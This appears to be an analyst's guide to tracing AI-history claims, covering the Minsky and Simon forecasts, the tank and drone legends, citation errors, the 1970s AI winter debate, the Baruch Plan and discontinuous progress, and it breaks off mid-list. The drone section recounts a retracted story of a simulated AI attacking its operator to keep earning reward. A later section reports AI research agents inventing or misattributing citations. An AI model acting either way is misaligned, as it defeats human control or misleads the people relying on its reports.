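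Darrach and Minsky were the people best placed to know what Minsky said, and Minsky denied saying it. According to Daniel Crevier's 1993 history of AI, Minsky denied the quotation when he saw the article and issued a letter denouncing it. In an interview published in 1997, he said that the quotation was "made up". The earlier denial is stronger evidence, because by 1997 the forecast had clearly failed, which gave Minsky a good reason to disown it that he didn't have in 1970. However, the evidence for the earlier denial comes from later histories, and in 2016 Muehlhauser was still asking whether anyone had a copy of the long rebuttal that Minsky was said to have written.

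Analysts also have good reasons to distrust Darrach. He misspelled the robot's name throughout and called Alan Turing "Ronald". He wrote that Shakey could travel around the moon for months without instructions from Earth, but according to Crevier it could barely navigate a straight corridor. Bert Raphael, who had spent a lot of time with Darrach at the laboratory, said Darrach described things he had never seen. The team was changing computers during his visit and demonstrated nothing for him.

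But Minsky's account of his own views is unreliable too. He recalled agreeing with his colleague John McCarthy that an intelligent system would take between four and four hundred years. Muehlhauser found no endorsement of this estimate by Minsky before 1981 and no similar remark by McCarthy before 1977, so Minsky may have been remembering a later opinion. In 1967 he had written that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. Someone who believed that could well have said something like what Darrach printed. Still, an analyst who wants to show that Minsky was optimistic should cite the 1967 passage, which he certainly wrote, and leave out the three-to-eight-year prediction.

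### Simon's "any work that a man can do"

Nobody disputes that Herbert Simon, an economist and another founder of AI, wrote the second quotation. In 1960 he predicted that machines would be capable, within twenty years, "of doing any work that a man can do". People usually quote the sentence without its first word, "Technologically". In the next sentence, which begins with "Economically", Simon listed the kinds of work in which people would keep their greatest comparative advantage.

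Comparative advantage is the principle that work should go to whoever is *relatively* better at it. Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, gives the example of someone who is better than a colleague at both management and secretarial work. She should still leave the secretarial work to him if her lead in management is larger. Simon applied the same reasoning to people and machines. He expected people to keep jobs that involved working in rough or irregular surroundings, some kinds of non-routine problem-solving, and some face-to-face service.

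Langlois thinks the central argument of Simon's essay on whether machines would manage the corporation is comparative advantage. He thinks the essay's predictions hold up remarkably well, unlike Simon's better-known predictions about AI research.

Simon's economic argument is compatible with his technical claim, because comparative advantage applies even when machines can do every job. Machines in 1980 could not do all the work a man could do, so a critic can fairly say that Simon got this wrong. But the context of his claim does rule out the common reading that he expected machines to take over all human work by then. Muehlhauser concludes that it isn't clear Simon was predicting human-level AI at all.

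Later versions have also changed the date. AGIRecord, a website that lists AI forecasts, dates the prediction to 1965, citing a book Simon published that year, and so puts the deadline at 1985. It marks the forecast as incorrect and leaves out comparative advantage. The five-year shift doesn't change that verdict, but it would matter to anyone calculating how far ahead forecasters tend to place their predictions.

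### What survives

There is better evidence that early AI researchers were optimistic. In a 1957 talk written with Allen Newell, Simon said that "there are now in the world machines that think, that learn, and that create", and that in a "visible future" they would handle the same range of problems as the human mind. He also predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. The text appeared in the journal *Operations Research* early in 1958, as Conversable Economist's *1957 When Machines That Think Learn and Create Arrived* (2020) records, so anyone can read it in full. I. J. Good, a British mathematician, guessed in 1962 that machines would begin designing much better machines in about 1978.

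These forecasts are the authors' own published words, and some include dates. But they come from a handful of people, and others in and around the field disagreed. At a 1961 panel, McCarthy told John Pierce of Bell Labs that his picture of computing was almost completely false, and Pierce answered that he was "not at all converted". The earliest survey Muehlhauser knew of, from 1972, covered 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field. Of those who answered, 27% expected human-level AI within 20 years and 42% thought it would take more than 50.

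An analyst can therefore say that several founders of AI expected human-level machines within a generation, but not that the whole field did. The Minsky and Simon quotations add little support for this claim, although people often present them as the main evidence. She should also be careful about what happened next, since Muehlhauser's sources disagree about when the first "AI winter" began.

### The tank that was really the weather

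Writers on AI safety have also spread poorly sourced accident stories. In the best-known one, the US Army trains a neural network to spot tanks hidden among trees. The network classifies the researchers' photographs perfectly but does no better than chance on new ones. The photographer took all the tank pictures in one kind of weather and all the others in another, so the network has learned to recognise the weather.

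*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects many versions of this story. Gwern and several other people searched for an original report for more than five years without finding one. The versions differ in the decade, the country and the number of photographs. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus described the tanks in sunshine, while Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, described them under cloud and warned that the story might not be true. Minsky also told the story, but blamed the way the film had been developed.

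Honest witnesses often disagree about details, so the contradictions alone don't show that somebody made the story up. It is more suspicious that every chain of citations ends in a fairly recent retelling, often by Hubert Dreyfus. In a 1992 article, he and his brother Stuart called the story a "legend". His book from the same year has nearly the same passage without that word, so someone who read only the book would have had no warning that the story might be untrue.

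There may be a real event behind the legend. In 2013 the computer scientist Edward Fredkin told Yudkowsky about a talk on a tank-detecting network that he had attended in Los Angeles some fifty years earlier. Fredkin had objected that one picture was taken on a sunny day and the other on a cloudy day, so the network had only learned to tell bright from dim. Gwern suggests that people repeated this objection until it became a finding. Gwern also found a real project at the company Philco-Ford in the early 1960s, which looked for tanks in aerial photographs. The team did not mention such a failure in its published paper, and had already considered how to remove differences in brightness in earlier research.

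This reconstruction is plausible, but nobody has shown that Fredkin heard a talk about that project. The Army classified the project's final reports, so historians can't rule out a failure that only those reports describe. Gwern writes in one place that the story is definitely not real as people usually tell it, and in another that it "probably never happened", which is about as strong a claim as the evidence supports.

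Safety writers don't need the story, because researchers have properly documented the same kind of problem. Gwern cites a 2011 study by Torralba and Efros in which a program trained to recognise cars in one collection of images fell from 57% to 36% accuracy on another. The loss was serious, but much less dramatic than a fall to chance. Careful research can also become legend. In 2016 Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a program to tell wolves from dogs by the snow in the background, to see whether people would notice. A year later, another writer described this as an accident.

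### The drone that killed its operator

The drone story is recent enough to trace almost day by day. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. The Society wrote in its conference report, which Willison (2023) quoted on his blog, that "one simulated test saw" an AI-controlled drone attack its human operator. In this account, training had rewarded the drone for destroying missile sites, and the operator kept forbidding it to do so. On 2 June The Irish Times, in *AI controlled US military drone reportedly kills operator in test* (2023), described this as a virtual test staged by the US military.

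Looking for denials would have exposed the mistake, but checking whether the source could have known would not have, because Hamilton's job put him in an excellent position to know. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *US colonel causes stir over potential challenges when using generative AI* reports that the Air Force denied on the Thursday evening that any such test had taken place, and that the Society announced on the Friday that Hamilton had retracted his comments. Task & Purpose's *Air Force said AI drone killed its human operator in a simulation* quotes an Air Force spokesperson who called the scenario a hypothetical thought experiment. An update to The War Zone's *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Drone Went Full Terminator in Air Force Test* reports that Hamilton agreed he "mis-spoke" and said that the scenario came from outside the military.

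Discounting both denials would not make the story credible, even though the Air Force had an obvious motive to deny it and Hamilton worked for the Air Force. The story rested on Hamilton's talk, which is not good evidence if his word is unreliable. Hamilton did maintain that the outcome was plausible. An analyst can cite that as the opinion of an officer who tested military AI, but she can't list the story as an accident, or even as an experimental result.

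### Why repetition is not confirmation

An analyst who searched for the drone story that week would have found many articles describing the simulation, and might have taken their number as confirmation. Likelihood ratios show why this would be a mistake. Suppose she starts at even odds, 1 to 1, and reads an account with a likelihood ratio of 3, which raises her odds to 3 to 1. If she then reads two more accounts that are equally informative, and all three are independent, each multiplies her odds by 3 again, bringing them to 27 to 1.

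Suppose instead that the second and third writers copied the first. They would have repeated the first account whether or not it was true, so once she has counted that account, each copy has a likelihood ratio of 1 and her odds stay at 3 to 1. Many real cases fall between these extremes, for example when a reporter repeats an earlier article but also telephones someone who was there. The middle row below assumes a ratio of 1.5 for each later account.

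| Three accounts | Calculation | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 | 27 to 1 | 96% |
| Partly dependent | 1 × 3 × 1.5 × 1.5 | 6.75 to 1 | 87% |
| Copies of one account | 1 × 3 × 1 × 1 | 3 to 1 | 75% |

An analyst who mistakes copies for independent accounts thinks she has a 4% chance of being wrong when she has a 25% chance, and finding more copies would not lower it. The number of retellings mostly reflects how much people like a story. In the retellings of the tank story that Gwern collected, several writers said it was probably false.

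Writers who copy without admitting it often leave signs, such as repeated phrases or mistakes. For example, The War Zone and Task & Purpose both call the Royal Aeronautical Society the "Royal Aerospace Society". One may have copied the other, or two reporters may have made the same easy slip. Either way, neither article is independent evidence of what Hamilton told the Society, since both relied on the Society's statement.

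The same counting rule applies to evidence against a claim. The denials of the *Life* quotation in Crevier's history, McCorduck's history and the 1997 interview all come from Minsky, so they count as one. Raphael's complaint is separate evidence about Darrach, as is the name "Ronald Turing", which anyone can check in the magazine.

Forecasts in a collection may not be independent either. Muehlhauser sorted one collection of published AI forecasts and found that about 70% came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and people whom one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012. Members of a close-knit circle influence one another, so twenty of their forecasts are weaker evidence than twenty independent ones.

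### How often citations are wrong

Tracing every claim would take far too long, so it helps to know how often scholars misreport their sources. The best measurements come from medicine. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) combined 46 studies that had checked about 32,000 quotations against their sources, where a "quotation" is any claim attributed to a source, even if reworded. The estimate was that 16.9% were wrong in some way and 8.0% seriously misrepresented the source. A minor error might be writing "42 patients" when the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. A serious one might be citing a paper for a claim about a disease that the paper never mentions.

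The rate of quotation errors has not improved since the 1980s, though comparing the new figure with an earlier one could suggest that it had. *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015), by the same two researchers, put the rate at 25.4% for all errors and 11.9% for serious ones. These estimates were too high because some of the underlying studies reported only how many references they had checked, and dividing errors by references overstates the rate when authors cite one reference several times. When Baethge and Jergas corrected for this, the original 28 studies gave a rate of 17.0% for all errors, almost the same as the new figure.

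Individual studies vary widely, and AI policy differs from medicine, but policy reports without peer review are probably not much more accurate than medical journals. Errors also accumulate as writers cite one another. If each retelling had an independent 8% chance of introducing a serious error, and nobody corrected any, a claim retold three times would have about a 22% chance of containing at least one.

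### Errors by AI research assistants

Many analysts now ask an AI model to do the tracing. How well this works depends heavily on whether the model can search. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (Topaz, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models without web access by removing one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asking the models to supply it. Among the five models released in 2026, 35.3% of answers named a paper that the researchers could not find in any of four indexes, and only 31.8% were correct in every detail. The best of all 26 models, Claude Opus 4.6, was fully correct 54.6% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 invented the fewest references (10.2%), partly because it declined to answer about half the time. When models named a real paper but got the authors wrong, they typically had the first author right and made up the rest.

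Models that can search are more likely to cite the wrong paper than to invent one. *OpenBioRQ*, a June 2026 test of research agents on unsolved biomedical questions, found that the agents had invented only 0.7% of 4,863 identifiers, the codes that point to a paper or a clinical trial, but that about 15.9% of their citations led to the wrong paper. Checking that a reference exists would therefore catch very few of these agents' errors, so the analyst has to open the paper and look for the claim.

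Web addresses are less reliable than those identifiers. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested mostly 2025 models and counted an address as invented if it was dead and a large web archive had no copy of it. By that measure, "deep research" agents, which search in many steps and write long reports, invented 10.7% of their addresses, compared with 4.8% for models that ran a simple search. Of the two agents, Google's invented 13.3% and OpenAI's 3.5%. When the researchers gave three models a tool for checking links, the share of dead addresses fell below 1%, but the tool can't check whether a working page supports the claim.

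High scores on historical questions can hide the mistakes that matter most for tracing a claim. *Lost in Historical Time?* (Trzoss, Dudzic and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on the Polish school-leaving examination in history. The best two, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored about 96%, while human candidates averaged 44%. One of the hardest questions for the models was which of three documents had been written first, which an analyst also needs to know when looking for a claim's origin. Three models answered correctly on every attempt, GPT-5.4 did so once in three attempts, and the other four never did. On a similar question, most of the models worked out the order from what the documents described, rather than from who had written them and when.

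Models also tended to agree with the proposition in an essay topic, even when the examiners expected a counterargument. GPT-5.4 failed to argue against it in two thirds of such attempts. An analyst who asks a model to confirm that Minsky predicted human-level AI by 1978 should probably also ask it, separately, for evidence that he didn't. *Can LLMs Act as Historians?* (2026) tested 18 models on 400 expert-written questions about the Chinese imperial examination system, and even the best models struggled with the complex ones.

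Invented references are also getting into published work, where later readers may try to follow them. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) examined computing education papers and confirmed 3 such references in one major conference's 2025 proceedings and 17 in its 2026 proceedings. These numbers are small, but they include only cases the researchers could verify. One of the references gave the title and venue of a real paper, but every author listed was wrong. An analyst who finds a reference like that should search for the title alone before concluding that the source doesn't exist.

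## What to do when historians disagree

An analyst who has traced every claim to its source can still find that two careful historians disagree. More research may help her, depending on what they disagree about.

### Four kinds of disagreement

Some disputes are about facts, such as when the US Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which told the Defense Department to pay only for research with a direct military use. The amendment mattered to AI because the department's research agency, ARPA (renamed DARPA in 1972), funded most American work in the field. *Funding a Revolution* (National Research Council, 1999) dates the amendment to 1969. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) places it in the defence appropriation act of 1970 and adds that Congress repealed it a year later. *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (Haigh, 2023) describes Congress passing such a law in 1973. The first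 two dates probably refer to one law, which Congress passed in late 1969 for the 1970 budget year. An analyst can settle the question by looking up the statutes. The answer matters because a law from 1969 can't have been a reaction to a British report published in 1973. Other factual disputes stay open because no record survives.

Historians also disagree about where a period begins and ends. Some histories of AI start a slump near 1973, while Russell and Norvig's textbook, as Muehlhauser notes, describes "a dose of reality" lasting from 1966 to 1973. Archives can't settle this, because people label periods afterwards. The analyst can only state a rule, such as "years in which funding, after inflation, was at least a quarter below its earlier peak", and then look for the funding figures.

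An analyst's choice of dates can change her results a good deal. In a copy archived in 2014, Wikipedia's article *AI winter* listed major slumps in 1974–80 and 1987–93, and a later version extended the second to 2000. She will find that AI spent 9% of the 70 years from 1956 to 2026 in decline if she counts only the slump of 1987–93, but 27% if she counts both slumps and uses the later end date.

Disputes about causes depend on what would have happened otherwise, which nobody observed. Evidence can still narrow these disputes. Dates can rule out a supposed cause that came too late, and minutes and private letters can show what worried the people who made a decision. A comparison with another country may show that the same thing happened there without the supposed cause. Often several causes remain, any of which might have been enough to produce the outcome.

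Historians who agree about what happened and why can still disagree about how important it was. Galanos, in *To Have Done with The Metaphor of Summers and Winters*, quotes Roland and Shiman on the results of a billion-dollar DARPA computing programme that began in 1983. They wrote that at a coarse level AI fell into another winter, but at a fine level AI techniques, including many from the programme, ended up in cars, consumer electronics and medical devices. Both statements can be true, so more evidence won't decide between them. The analyst has to say what the event is supposed to be important for. The coarse view is more useful for forecasting research budgets, and the fine view for forecasting how widely people will use a technology.

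### Was there an AI winter in the 1970s?

People who argue about the first AI winter, a period in which funding for AI research and confidence in it collapsed, usually disagree in several of these ways at once, not only about the facts. In the usual account, it lasted from about 1974 to 1980 and began in Britain.

By the early 1970s, Britain's Science Research Council was concerned that AI research was not delivering what researchers had promised. It asked James Lighthill, an eminent applied mathematician who had never worked on AI, for an independent view. In *Artificial Intelligence* (1973), Lighthill said he was describing how the field appeared to a lay person after two months of reading and talking to researchers. He approved of work on industrial automation and of computer studies of the brain. He dismissed the research meant to connect them, much of which aimed at building intelligent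 robots, and he doubted that AI was a single field. In *Brain boxes*, Bushell (2025) calls the report's impact "seismic" and writes that British funding for basic AI research quickly dried up. According to one history that Muehlhauser quotes, the government ended its support in all but two universities.

The American evidence concerns defence funding. According to the National Research Council, Lighthill's report led the Defense Department to set up a panel on DARPA's AI programme, and DARPA then moved funds out of robotics, which hurt laboratories such as SRI in California. George Heilmeier, who became DARPA's director in 1975, demanded milestones and practical results. Roland and Shiman report that the share of the agency's computing office budget spent on basic research fell from about 60% at the start of the 1970s to 42% in the 1980 budget. The office's total budget stagnated under Heilmeier,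 and DARPA's total funding, adjusted for inflation, fell steadily from 1970 to 1976. Roland and Shiman call this period an "AI Autumn".

These figures show a squeeze on basic research, but not how much money AI lost, because DARPA's total budget and its computing office's budget both covered many other subjects. The National Research Council concluded that the money going to Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford did not "diminish much". But these laboratories clearly lost freedom. Allen Newell of Carnegie Mellon recalled that in the 1960s his group regarded ARPA's money as its own and told the agency only in general terms how it would spend it. Heilmeier complained that AI researchers wanted "a cashier's booth set up in the Pentagon". Researchers used to the old arrangement could easily have experienced the new one as a collapse, even with a similar budget.

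### What Lighthill's report was for

In *What is science for?*, Agar (2020) found from Lighthill's papers that the council had given Lighthill a preliminary steer, so the report was less independent than it appeared. Agar also argues that Lighthill believed throughout his career that the best research stays close to practical problems. If so, Lighthill would probably have judged any field without such problems harshly, however much progress it had made.

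Haigh goes further, writing that the council commissioned the report specifically to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh, the main British centre for AI. Bushell accepts that Lighthill was strongly steered and suggests a financial motive, since Edinburgh and Sussex, the other main centre, both wanted expensive American computers. He also describes a department at Edinburgh that was already quarrelling over administrative duties and access to equipment. One of its leading scientists, Christopher Longuet-Higgins, sided with Lighthill when the council asked for comments.

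This evidence concerns why British funding fell, not whether it fell. The reason matters to anyone who expects AI funding to collapse whenever results fall short of the hype. If the council wanted to avoid a large bill and end a troublesome arrangement at one university, the British cut supports that expectation less strongly, though it still gives some support because the council was also disappointed with the results.

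Lighthill later denied that he had done harm. In a 1982 letter that Agar quotes, he claimed the changes after his report "greatly helped AI work at Edinburgh to flourish" while Michie moved to the sidelines. He had an obvious interest in believing this. A month before the letter, two other scientists had recommended a significant upgrade of Edinburgh's AI staff and facilities. That could mean the work there had earned more support or had lacked it for too long.

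### The case against a winter

Nils Nilsson, an AI researcher who worked at SRI in the 1970s, remembered the period differently. In *Boomtimes*, Nilsson (2013) acknowledges that the Mansfield Amendment and the Lighthill report caused difficulties for basic research, but says that the promise of applications sustained overall funding from government and industry. He calls roughly 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes". His account is more persuasive than a DARPA official's would be, because his laboratory lost funding. But his decade includes the early 1980s, when companies were investing heavily in "expert systems", programs that applied specialists' rules to narrow problems. He places the peak of excitement in the mid-1980s, and a boom then can't show that the field was also doing well in 1976.

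Haigh argues that there was no first AI winter. His main evidence is the membership of SIGART, the AI interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). SIGART had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by mid-1978. Membership grew by about 23% a year in the supposed worst years, compared with roughly 19% a year before them. The general growth of computing doesn't explain this, since the ACM as a whole grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978. Haigh also found that the phrase "artificial intelligence" became steadily more common in a large collection of English texts during the 1970s.

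Haigh attributes the memory of an AI winter partly to the people who wrote the field's history. ARPA had given its big contracts to a few elite laboratories, without formal competition. Researchers from those laboratories were the most likely to give keynote speeches and write memoirs, so later readers could mistake their few bad years for bad years across the whole field. In 1977, for example, nearly 1,000 people registered for the main international AI conference, but six of its nine invited papers came from Herbert Simon, Marvin Minsky, John McCarthy and people trained by Simon or one of his students.

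The available accounts don't fit this explanation very well, though it is a plausible way for a false memory to form. Nilsson belonged to that elite, and he remembered a boom. The National Research Council interviewed several leaders of AI research centres and still concluded that the money for the top three universities had barely fallen. Much of the evidence for a squeeze comes from DARPA's budgets, which don't depend on what professors remembered. Haigh also suggests that the idea of a 1970s winter comes more from online summaries than from scholarly history. That seems a better explanation, because people writing summaries can copy one another without checking the budgets.

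Membership is also an imperfect measure of the field's health. It doesn't measure funding, since someone who joined out of curiosity counts as much as the head of a laboratory. If total spending on AI had stayed level from 1973 to 1978 while membership grew 2.8 times, spending per member would have fallen by about 65%, and many members would have found it much harder to get a grant. Membership doesn't measure progress either, because a field can attract newcomers while its senior members are losing confidence. Muehlhauser found that his sources agreed on one thing, that by the early to mid-1970s most AI researchers had begun to realise how hard human-level AI would be. Danny Hillis, a newcomer at the time, recalled that MIT's laboratory was in "explosive growth" when he arrived in 1974 and that the problems looked more difficult a few years later.

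Analysts can test Haigh's measure by checking whether membership of AI societies fell after 1987, during the winter that he and nearly everyone else accept. If it fell, its rise in the 1970s is good evidence that there was no similar winter then. If it kept rising, membership doesn't track winters, and his figures are weak evidence about the 1970s.

Haigh concedes that the elite laboratories may have suffered, and he presents his figures as a first step. His general approach helps explain why he chose to count membership. On the page for his *AI History Project*, he says that he treats AI partly as a brand and partly as an established branch of computer science, with its own courses, journals and conferences. Roland and Shiman were writing about a DARPA programme, so they counted DARPA's money. Agar remarks on the surprising lack of general histories of AI by professional historians, so an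 analyst can't turn to a standard work that weighs both membership and funding.

On this evidence, the British government cut basic AI research sharply, American defence officials pushed researchers towards applications, and many researchers lowered their expectations, but the number of people interested in AI grew quickly. An analyst can report all of this without calling the period a "winter". She needs to decide whether it was one only if she wants to calculate how often winters happen.

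### Putting the dispute into a forecast

Suppose she wants the probability that a new AI winter will begin within ten years. The simplest method assumes that winters begin at random and at a constant average rate. If *n* winters have begun in *T* years, the probability of at least one more in the next *t* years is

P = 1 − e^(−nt/T)

where e is about 2.718. The fraction nt/T is the number of winters to expect in *t* years, and e^(−nt/T) is the probability of getting none.

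The record covers the 70 years from 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College launched the field, to 2026. Haigh counts one AI winter in that time, which makes the probability of at least one in a ten-year period 1 − e^(−10/70), or 13%. The usual count is two, which makes it 1 − e^(−20/70), or 25%.

To combine them, she gives each account a weight equal to the probability that it is right. If *w* is the probability that the 1970s included a winter, her forecast is

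P = w × 25% + (1 − w) × 13%

With equal weights, this gives 19%. The same method works for any number of accounts, provided that the weights add up to 100%.

Equal weights are reasonable for an analyst who has no view of the dispute, but the resulting forecast depends on which accounts she includes. In 1966 an official committee gave a damning assessment of machine translation, and the US government stopped funding it. An account that also counted this as an AI winter would have three winters, which gives a probability of 35%. Adding that account and weighting all three equally would raise her forecast from 19% to 24%, even though she had learned nothing new about the 1970s. She also shouldn't set weights by counting publications, because many of those that mention two winters probably copied the idea from others.

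She should decide what she means by "winter" before setting any weights. A weight should express doubt about what happened, but much of the argument over the 1970s is about what the word means. If a winter is a fall in the number of people in the field, SIGART's growth makes *w* close to zero. If it is a steep cut in British funding for basic research, *w* is close to 100%. Averaging those two numbers wouldn't give the probability of either event.

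Suppose she defines a winter as an inflation-adjusted fall of at least a third in US government spending on AI research within five years. She can then start from even odds and use likelihood ratios to set the weight. The probabilities in this table are invented.

| Evidence | Probability if spending fell by a third | Probability if it didn't | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIGART membership nearly tripled | 60% | 90% | 0.67 |
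| DARPA's total budget fell and its computing budget stagnated | 70% | 35% | 2 |
| Money for the top three universities barely fell | 20% | 60% | 0.33 |

Multiplying the three ratios gives odds of about 0.44 to 1, so *w* is 31% and the forecast is 17%. Another analyst might choose different probabilities, but the table would show where they disagreed. A useful next step would be to look for DARPA's yearly spending on AI alone, which would be much better evidence than anything in the table.

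She also has to apply her definition to the winter that everyone accepts. According to the National Research Council, total federal spending on AI research rose from $257 million in 1987 to $274 million in 1988, when that winter had supposedly begun. The DARPA budget that included basic AI research later fell, from $35 million in 1991 to $22 million in 1996. So a winter defined by government spending may have started several years after the one people remember, and she would need figures for the whole government to be sure it happened at all.

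Changing the weight by ten percentage points changes the forecast by only about one point, so it isn't worth spending weeks deciding between 40% and 50%. Even if historians agree on the count, the rate is very uncertain because there have been so few AI winters. Analysts also have to judge separately whether a rate from those decades applies to present-day AI.

When she publishes the forecast, she should give the 13%, the 25% and the weight as well as the average. The average is the right number for a single bet, but a reader who finds Haigh convincing will want the 13%, and anyone who later finds DARPA's accounts can correct the forecast only if they know what went into it. The separate figures also show whether the historical dispute matters to a decision. Suppose a research institute would build up a reserve fund if the risk of a winter were above 20%. The average of 19% is below that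 threshold, but the risk is 25% under one of the two historical accounts, so the institute might pay a historian to investigate. If it would act only above 40%, both estimates would be too low to justify the fund, and it could leave the question alone.

### Why the Baruch Plan failed

Unlike the winter dispute, which changes a number, disputes about causes can change what an analyst recommends. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, proposed to the United Nations that an international body control uranium and carry out all dangerous nuclear work. He based the plan on the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, an American study from earlier that year, and added penalties for violators that no country could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only when the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted countries to ban and destroy nuclear weapons first. The two sides never agreed,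 and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949.

People who write about AI governance have drawn different lessons from this. Zaidi and Dafoe's reading favours starting early. They blame secrecy, among other causes, but also see the years from 1944 to 1951 as a rare opportunity. As Hatz summarises their argument, the shock of the bomb made governments seriously consider proposals that would normally have seemed naive. Zaidi and Dafoe also warn that secrecy can damage both an organisation's own deliberations and the trust that cooperation needs.

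Boudreaux and colleagues blame the plan's failure on its one-sided terms. They contrast the plan with the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which they say became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop the bomb spreading further. They doubt that the major powers will reach a similar agreement on AI until they share an understanding of what a stable balance would look like and what they would gain from restraint. Their advice about timing is nearly the opposite of Zaidi and Dafoe's. If Zaidi and Dafoe are right, waiting could waste the best opportunity, but if Boudreaux and colleagues are right, an early treaty will probably fail unless the leading country gives up some of its lead.

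Cold War historians have generally paid more attention to what each government was willing to risk. Barton Bernstein, writing in the *Journal of American History* in 1974, argued that neither the United States nor the Soviet Union would take the risks that the other required for an agreement. Gregg Herken, in *The Winning Weapon* (1980), stressed how much American policy relied on the belief that the country's atomic monopoly would last, which gave officials little reason to make concessions. David Holloway, who had more Soviet evidence, described in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) how Stalin set up a crash programme within weeks of Hiroshima and was determined to have a Soviet bomb. On that reading, probably no plan acceptable to Washington would have stopped him.

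These historians weren't giving advice about AI, so the lessons beside their names are inferences from their work.

| Main reason for failure | Source | Lesson for an AI agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy, domestic politics and rising tension | Zaidi and Dafoe | Start early and negotiate openly |
| Terms that preserved American dominance | Boudreaux and colleagues | Don't ask a rival to accept permanent second place |
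| Risks that neither side would take | Bernstein | Begin with steps that cost little if the other side cheats |
| American faith in a lasting monopoly | Herken | Check how long the leader's advantage will really last |
| Stalin's determination to have a bomb | Holloway | Plan for the possibility that no offer will work |

Some of these readings are compatible. Herken's overconfident Americans would naturally have offered the one-sided terms that Boudreaux and colleagues describe. It is harder to tell whether the Soviet Union would have accepted better terms. Stalin's crash programme began about ten months before Baruch presented his plan, which fits Holloway's reading. But a government open to a fair agreement might also have started building a bomb in case the talks failed. If there was an 80% chance that such a government would have done so, and a government determined to have the bomb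 was certain to, the crash programme favours Holloway's reading by a likelihood ratio of only 1.25.

Records of Soviet officials discussing which terms they could accept would be much stronger evidence. American files are fuller and were opened much earlier, so historians who rely on them may identify American mistakes more easily than Soviet intentions. An analyst who reads only English should be especially careful before concluding that different American behaviour would have saved the plan. Several of the causes may each have been enough to defeat it, in which case removing one would not have saved it.

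She can estimate how well "start early" and "wait until the rival catches up" would work under each reading, even though she can't average the two policies. Suppose an early treaty on equal terms has a 30% chance of success if one-sided terms were the main problem in 1946, and a 5% chance if the rival was always going to build the bomb. Suppose waiting has a 15% chance either way. (These numbers are invented too.) If *w* is now the probability that one-sided terms were the main problem, the early treaty's chance of success is 5% + 25% × *w*, which is better than waiting whenever *w* is above 40%. An analyst who puts *w* at 80% can recommend the early treaty without settling the dispute. If she puts it near 40%, she should find out more about what Stalin would have accepted before she recommends either policy.

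## Turning histories of technology into frequencies

The forecast of an AI winter rested on one or two past winters, so counting one more changed it a lot. An analyst who wants a steadier base rate needs more cases, which she usually gets by reading many short histories and coding each one as a row in a spreadsheet. To calculate a frequency, she has to define the event, list the cases that might contain it, choose a measure, code each case, deal with missing records, and decide what to divide by. Any of these decisions can change the result severalfold.

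AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially revised in 2020) is a useful example because its researchers published their data and many of their doubts. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop, wanted to know how often technologies leap ahead of their earlier trend, since a leap in AI would probably be more surprising and more dangerous than steady progress.

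### Defining a jump

The study calls a leap a "discontinuity" and measures it by how many years early the progress arrived:

size of jump = (progress since the last record ÷ earlier progress per year) − years since the last record

In the study's example, a technology had been improving by 2 units a year and stood at 600 units five years ago. A new development takes it to 800. The extra 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took only 5, so the jump is 95 years.

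A jump of at least ten years counts as "substantial" and one of at least a hundred as "large", so the example falls just short of "large". A jump is also "robust" if a researcher judged that the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to be a real departure from it. This judgment is subjective, and a second coder might classify some jumps differently.

The definition excludes some changes that people would call sudden. If a technology stands still for a century and then makes all the expected progress at once, AI Impacts (2019) counts that as catching up rather than as a jump. Fast but steady progress doesn't count either. The ratings of the best chess programs contained no jump of even ten years' progress between 1984 and 2018, although the programs went from beatable to unbeatable. An analyst who uses the study's numbers has to use this definition too. The numbers cover only departures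 from a trend, so they don't measure how likely AI is to improve quickly while staying on its trend.

### Listing cases and choosing measures

The group collected about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have made a sudden jump in progress. It asked on Facebook and Quora, offered a bounty for examples, and searched Google Images for graphs with abrupt bends. It chose among the suggestions without a formal procedure, and had yet to investigate about fifty of them when it described its methods.

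Whether a case counts as a jump can depend on what is measured. The first telegraph cable across the Atlantic, in 1858, was a jump of 2,085 years in the speed of sending a 140-character message. But the cable took 16 hours to send 98 words, and a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship, so there was no jump for long messages (Grace 2020, *Discontinuous progress in history*). Nuclear weapons were a jump of about 7,000 years in energy released per weight of explosive, but the study found no clear progress in energy per dollar.

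The study also found large jumps in eleven of the sixteen measures that describe a feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, but in none of the six that come closer to how well a product did its job, such as the effectiveness of a treatment for syphilis. The sample is small and not random, but the difference suggests that engineers can change one feature a lot when they are willing to sacrifice others. An analyst should therefore be wary of applying the rate of large jumps in measures like ship size to the usefulness of AI systems.

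### The results, and why 32% is too high

The researchers investigated 38 trends in 21 areas of technology. Twenty trends contained a jump of at least ten years, and twelve, or 32%, contained at least one that was both large and robust. There were 14 of these jumps, and ten events produced them:

- the Pyramid of Djoser, in about 2650 BC
- the steamship *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858
- the first and second transatlantic telegraph cables
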